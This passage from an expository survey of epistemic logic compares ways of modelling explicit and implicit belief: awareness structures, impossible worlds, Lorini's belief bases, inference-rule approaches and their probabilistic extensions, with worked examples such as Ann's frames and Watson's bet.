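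(Bφ ∧ B¬φ ∧ A(Bφ ∧ B¬φ)) ⇒ ○¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ).

If the politician believes both p and ¬p, and the sentence "I believe p and I believe ¬p" is in his awareness set, then at the next step he no longer believes both. The axiom does not specify which belief he gives up.

The axiom's effect depends heavily on what awareness means. If awareness is generated by primitive propositions, anyone aware of p is also aware of Bp ∧ B¬p, so the politician has to resolve the conflict at once, merely because he understands the word "budget". The axiom lets conflicts last only if someone can be aware of p without being aware of Bp ∧ B¬p.

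Being aware of a sentence also differs from thinking it true. A narrow-minded politician may have Bp ∧ B¬p on his list and consider it false in each of his frames, but the axiom still requires him to correct the conflict. Replacing A with B in the third condition would come closer to noticing an inconsistency, but narrow-minded agents would then never have to change their minds, because they cannot believe that they hold contradictory beliefs.

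### Impossible worlds

The hybrid keeps ordinary worlds and adds a filter. Hintikka suggested in 1975 that one could change the worlds instead. In Veikko Rantala's version, which Wansing adopts, a model has both ordinary worlds and non-normal ones, usually called impossible worlds. The usual rules fix the truth values of ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ at ordinary worlds, but at an impossible world the modeller stipulates the truth value of each formula separately, so p ∧ q may be true there and q ∧ p false.

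An agent believes φ when φ is true at every accessible world, ordinary or not. A formula is valid when it is true at every ordinary world of every model, so propositional logic does not change and p ∨ ¬p remains valid. But B(p ∨ ¬p) is not valid, because an agent may consider a world possible where p ∨ ¬p is false.

Wansing shows that every structure for general awareness yields a model of this kind that validates the same formulas. For each world s, the construction adds an impossible world where exactly the sentences in the awareness set at s are true. The worlds accessible for implicit belief stay the same, but for explicit belief the agent at s also has access to the new world. The agent therefore explicitly believes a sentence at s exactly when it is true at every previously accessible world and belongs to the awareness set, which is the original clause for B.

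He proves the same for local reasoning, with a less informative construction. For each agent and each ordinary world s, he adds an impossible world at which the true formulas are exactly those the agent explicitly believes at s. When Ann is on the bus, p and p ⇒ q are true at her impossible world, but q is not. To specify this world, the modeller must first work out from the frames what Ann believes. Impossible worlds can therefore reproduce every pattern of belief that frames produce, but the explanation for these patterns still comes from the frames.

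In the model that comes from Ann's frames, her beliefs are still closed under logical equivalence, because her impossible world inherits that property. The semantics does not require this, however. If the modeller makes ¬q ⇒ ¬p false at the impossible world and leaves p ⇒ q true, Ann believes the conditional without its contrapositive. A modeller who wants the closure can restore it by requiring that formulas with the same truth value at every ordinary world also agree at every accessible impossible world.

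This fits Wansing's view that "believes that" is like a predicate in first-order logic. It has no laws built into its meaning, so anyone who wants a law has to state it. Fagin and Halpern had complained that the rules for assigning truth values at impossible worlds tend to be unintuitive. Wansing replies that the alternatives a person considers need not obey classical logic, just as a database need not be consistent, and that Fagin and Halpern's logics can be read as special cases of his.

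The harder practical question is which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella discuss Alice, who does not know whether a number n is prime. If n is prime, it is prime at every possible world, so an awareness structure can only record that Alice is unaware of the sentence "n is prime". Unlike an awareness structure, a model with an impossible world where n is composite can represent her as considering that possible.

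They generate such worlds from an incomplete description. If Alice cares about three numbers, there are eight ways of labelling them prime or composite, and she starts with a world for each. Seven of these conflict with arithmetic, but she cannot tell which seven. A simple test excludes obviously impossible worlds, such as any world where 3 is composite, though it could not settle whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is prime. When she finds that the first number is prime, she drops the four worlds where it is composite.

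This makes the impossible worlds much less arbitrary, and it models the effect of computation well. But each of the eight worlds still obeys the rules for ¬ and ∧, so Alice can have false beliefs about arithmetic but still believes p ∧ q exactly when she believes q ∧ p. Separating these two sentences requires worlds that break the rules of propositional logic, and the description gives no guidance about such worlds.

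### Storing sentences

Replacing the collection of frames with a list of propositions would not separate equivalent sentences. *Explicit and Implicit Knowledge in Neighbourhood Models* (Velázquez-Quesada, 2013) extends the distinction between explicit and implicit knowledge to neighbourhood models. But equivalent sentences have the same truth set, so they remain inseparable wherever explicit knowledge depends on whether a truth set is on a list. Lorini replaces the propositions with sentences and derives the worlds from those sentences.

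In his logic, a state consists of a belief base for each agent and the set of primitive propositions that are true. A base can contain sentences about what other agents explicitly believe, but no sentences with L. Whether a stored sentence is true therefore depends only on the state itself. The semantics works as follows:

- Bφ is true at a state when φ is in the agent's base there.
- A state is one of the agent's doxastic alternatives when every sentence in the agent's base is true at it.
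- Lφ is true when φ is true at every alternative that is compatible with the common ground, which is what all the agents commonly believe.

In Lorini's two-agent example, agent 1's base is {p, B₂p} and agent 2's base is {p}. Both p and q are true, and the common ground is p ⇒ q, so only states where p ⇒ q holds count.

Agent 1's alternatives are the states where p and p ⇒ q are true and agent 2's base contains p. q is also true at all of these states, so L₁(p ∧ q) holds. Agent 2's alternatives are the states where p and p ⇒ q are true, so L₂(p ∧ q) holds too. Neither agent explicitly believes q, because q is in neither base.

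Agent 1 also implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes p ∧ q, because at each of agent 1's alternatives, agent 2's base contains p, which together with the common ground implies p ∧ q. Agent 2 does not implicitly believe the same of agent 1. Agent 2's base contains nothing about agent 1, so one of agent 2's alternatives is a state where agent 1's base is empty. In that state, agent 1 considers possible some states where p is false, so L₂L₁p is false.

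Lorini's theorems concern models in which every agent has at least one alternative at every state. The example meets this condition only if its common ground also excludes states where an agent's stored sentences cannot all be true.

An agent whose belief base is {p ∧ q} explicitly believes p ∧ q but not q ∧ p, because whether a formula is in the base depends on how it is written. Explicit belief is therefore not closed under logical equivalence. The agent does not explicitly believe p either.

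If Ann's base is {p, p ⇒ q}, the truth sets of its two members are her two frames, and their intersection is her set of alternatives, as in local reasoning. The table compares her explicit beliefs in four models. Two of them use an awareness set, which contains p, p ⇒ q, p ∨ q and q. In the model of general awareness, her only alternative is w1.

| Sentence | Frames | General awareness | Frames and awareness | Belief base |
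|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| p ⇒ q | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬q ⇒ ¬p | yes | no | no | no |
| p ∨ q | yes | yes | yes | no |
| q | no | yes | no | no |

She implicitly believes all five sentences in every model.

### The embedding into general awareness

Lorini translates his logic into general awareness by keeping each formula unchanged and reading B and L as Fagin and Halpern do. Given a model with bases, he takes each agent's alternatives as its accessible worlds and its base as its awareness set. Every sentence in the base is true at all the alternatives, so the agent explicitly believes exactly the sentences in its base. To turn an awareness model into a model with bases, he takes each agent's base to be the sentences in its awareness set that are true at every accessible world.

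The second direction leaves a gap because, as Giordani objected, an agent in an awareness structure may implicitly believe more than follows from its explicit beliefs. Lorini closes the gap by adding to each base a new letter that is true at exactly the agent's accessible worlds. Everything the agent implicitly believes then follows from its base, and formulas without the new letters keep their truth values. Making implicit belief follow from explicit belief therefore changes what the models mean, but not which formulas of the shared language are satisfiable, so Giordani's objection is right about the structures but does not affect the logic of B and L.

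Satisfiability for belief bases is PSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE because the translation is short and satisfiability for general awareness is PSPACE-complete when each agent must have at least one accessible world. It is PSPACE-hard because reasoning about L alone is PSPACE-hard.

Lorini and Romero's *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* (2019) gives a direct procedure that breaks a formula into its parts and looks for contradictions. Only one of its rules concerns explicit belief. It adds Lφ whenever Bφ appears, which corresponds to the logic's only axiom that mentions B, Bφ ⇒ Lφ.

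The belief-base logic is intended for robots that reason about people. Such a robot should be able to distinguish what a person could infer from what the person actually has in mind, and standard epistemic logic represents only what the person could infer. Belief bases also make private learning simple to model, because when one agent learns something that others do not, the modeller just adds a sentence to that agent's base. In the usual logics of information change, the modeller has to copy the whole model, with one copy for the agent who learned something and one for the others, so a series of private messages can make the model grow exponentially.

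The saving matters even without any learning. De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)*, calculate that a game in which four players each hold five cards from a pack of 50 needs a Kripke model with about 5.5 × 10²³ worlds. Their semantics instead computes alternatives from bases as needed. It also covers desires, where an agent desires α when its base contains a sentence stating that α leads to a reward.

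They also show how to make implicit belief introspective, which it is not in Lorini's original logic. Agent 2 in the example implicitly believes p, but it considers possible some states where its own base is empty, so it does not implicitly believe that it implicitly believes p. If an agent considers a state possible only when its base there is the same as its actual base, both introspection principles hold for L.

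### Awareness computed from the base

Lorini's first logic has no awareness operator, which he considers an advantage because the notion of awareness is so ambiguous. Lorini and Song reintroduce awareness in a form the modeller can compute. An agent is aware of a formula when every primitive proposition in it occurs somewhere in the agent's belief base.

Explicit belief still implies implicit belief and awareness, but those two together no longer imply explicit belief. With the base {p, p ⇒ q}, Ann implicitly believes q, and she is aware of q because it occurs in a stored sentence. She does not explicitly believe q, because it is not itself in her base. Lorini and Song explain such cases as ones where the agent has not yet inferred the sentence. The logic of general awareness rules out such cases because it defines explicit belief, B, as implicit belief together with awareness.

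Lorini and Song take awareness in their own logic to concern relevance, meaning which propositions the agent is thinking about. They take awareness in the logic of general awareness to concern accessibility, meaning which facts the agent can assess instantly. The idea that awareness turns implicit belief into explicit belief makes sense only on the accessibility reading.

Their logic lies between Fagin and Halpern's logic of general awareness and the version where awareness is generated by primitive propositions. They translate the latter into their logic, where its explicit belief becomes implicit belief plus awareness. They translate their own logic into general awareness by adding extra letters that record which primitive propositions each agent is aware of. Satisfiability is again PSPACE-complete.

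If awareness is derived from beliefs, an agent can be aware of p only if it explicitly believes some sentence that contains p. Someone who is merely wondering whether there is life on Europa must therefore have a stored belief about it, if only the tautology that there is or there isn't. Lorini and Song accept this, and describe thinking and imagining as subordinate to the agent's beliefs. This seems backwards for a person who meets a new idea and has no opinion on it yet.

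### Choosing which inferences an agent makes

Representing explicit beliefs as a bare list of sentences separates equivalent sentences, but it also removes every connection between beliefs. Someone can then explicitly believe "it is Monday and the museum is shut" without explicitly believing "it is Monday". Any normal person reasons more than this, but not enough for their explicit beliefs to be closed under logical equivalence.

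The modeller can start with a fixed set of sentences and add whatever an incomplete set of inference rules can derive from them, as in Konolige's work, which Halpern and Pucella use as their example. With the rule "from φ ∧ ψ, infer φ and infer ψ", the agent believes the parts of any conjunction it believes. With a rule for swapping conjuncts, an agent who believes p ∧ q would also believe q ∧ p, but one who believes p ⇒ q could still fail to believe its contrapositive. On this approach, a student who cannot get from x + a = b to x = b − a lacks one rule.

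Computer security offers a case where the right rules are clear. In the standard model by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, an adversary who intercepts messages can split a combined message into its parts and decrypt a message if it has the key, but it cannot break a code. Suppose it holds key k₁ and intercepts two messages, one containing key k₂ encrypted with k₁ and the other a secret encrypted with k₂. It decrypts the first, obtains k₂, and reads the second. Without k₁, it learns neither k₂ nor the secret. The adversary knows exactly what these rules yield, so an analyst can reason about it without assuming it can factor large numbers.

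Most agents have too many explicit beliefs to list, so a modeller can instead give rules for deriving them. If the rules include modus ponens and the usual axioms of propositional logic, the agent believes every tautology. To avoid this, the modeller must leave something out of the rules or limit how often the agent may use them. Halpern and Pucella cover both options with an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to each sentence. The agent knows the sentences to which the algorithm answers "Yes", and the algorithm may stop after a fixed time.

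That helps only when someone can specify the algorithm. If Alice wants to reason about whether an eavesdropper has decrypted her message, but has no idea what method the eavesdropper uses, she is better served by an awareness structure in which the eavesdropper is aware of the contents in some worlds and not in others. Halpern and Pucella argue that every approach leaves the modeller with something to justify, whether it is the stored sentences, the awareness sets, the algorithm or the impossible worlds. A robot's belief base is easy to justify because its designer knows what it stores. Why Ann's base contains these sentences and no others is as open a question as why she has these two frames.

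### When the approaches are equally expressive

The approaches at first seem equal in which beliefs they allow. Halpern and Pucella consider lists of known sentences, awareness structures, algorithms and impossible worlds. For any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent explicitly believes exactly those sentences, whatever the facts are. With impossible worlds, for example, the only accessible world is an impossible one where exactly those sentences are true. Lists, algorithms and impossible worlds, like general awareness without seriality, therefore impose no laws on B beyond propositional tautologies.

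On this basis, the textbook ranks lists, awareness and impossible worlds as equally expressive, and all three as more expressive than local reasoning. The three tie only if an agent may have no accessible worlds. If at least one world must be accessible, all of an agent's explicit beliefs in an awareness structure must be true together at some world. The agent can then believe p ∧ q without believing q ∧ p, but it cannot believe both p and ¬p. In local reasoning, an agent whose frames are all nonempty can believe both p and ¬p, but it cannot believe p ∧ q without believing q ∧ p. Neither of Fagin and Halpern's two logics then covers everything the other does, but the hybrid of frames and awareness covers both cases.

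Awareness and impossible worlds also give different laws of belief in the case Halpern and Pucella consider, where a single agent has the same accessible worlds everywhere. With impossible worlds, B(Bp) ⇒ Bp is valid. If the agent believes that it believes p, then Bp is true at some accessible possible world, so p is true at every accessible world and the agent believes p. In an awareness structure this can fail, because the agent may be aware of p at the accessible worlds but not at the actual one. It then believes that it believes p without believing p. The difference disappears for knowledge, where the actual world must be accessible. The only extra law for either approach is then that whatever the agent knows is true.

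### Probability

Adding degrees of belief makes the difference much larger. Halpern and Pucella assign a probability to each accessible world and define a sentence's probability as the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true.

In an awareness structure, the list limits what the agent explicitly believes but does not affect this calculation. Equivalent sentences therefore always have the same probability, and every tautology has probability 1, even for an agent who has never thought of it. An awareness structure cannot represent Elga and Rayo's Dr Watson as tempted by Moriarty's bet, because the sentence he would be betting on is a contradiction and has probability 0, whatever is on his list.

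Impossible worlds make this easy to model. If the worlds where the sentence is true have a total probability of 1/10, the £100 prize is worth £10 to him, so he pays the £5 stake. He can drop those worlds as he works through the sentence, much as Alice drops worlds when she finds that a number is prime.

This freedom is greater than one would like. An impossible world where φ and ¬φ are both true can make their probabilities add up to more than 1, and one where neither is true can make them add up to less. The only constraint left on a single sentence's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1. An agent may consider "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny", an easy mistake of the kind Elga and Rayo wanted to exclude. Alice's eight worlds avoid this because each obeys propositional logic, so her probabilities for a number being prime and being composite add up to 1. But for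 the same reason, they would give Watson's sentence a probability of 0.
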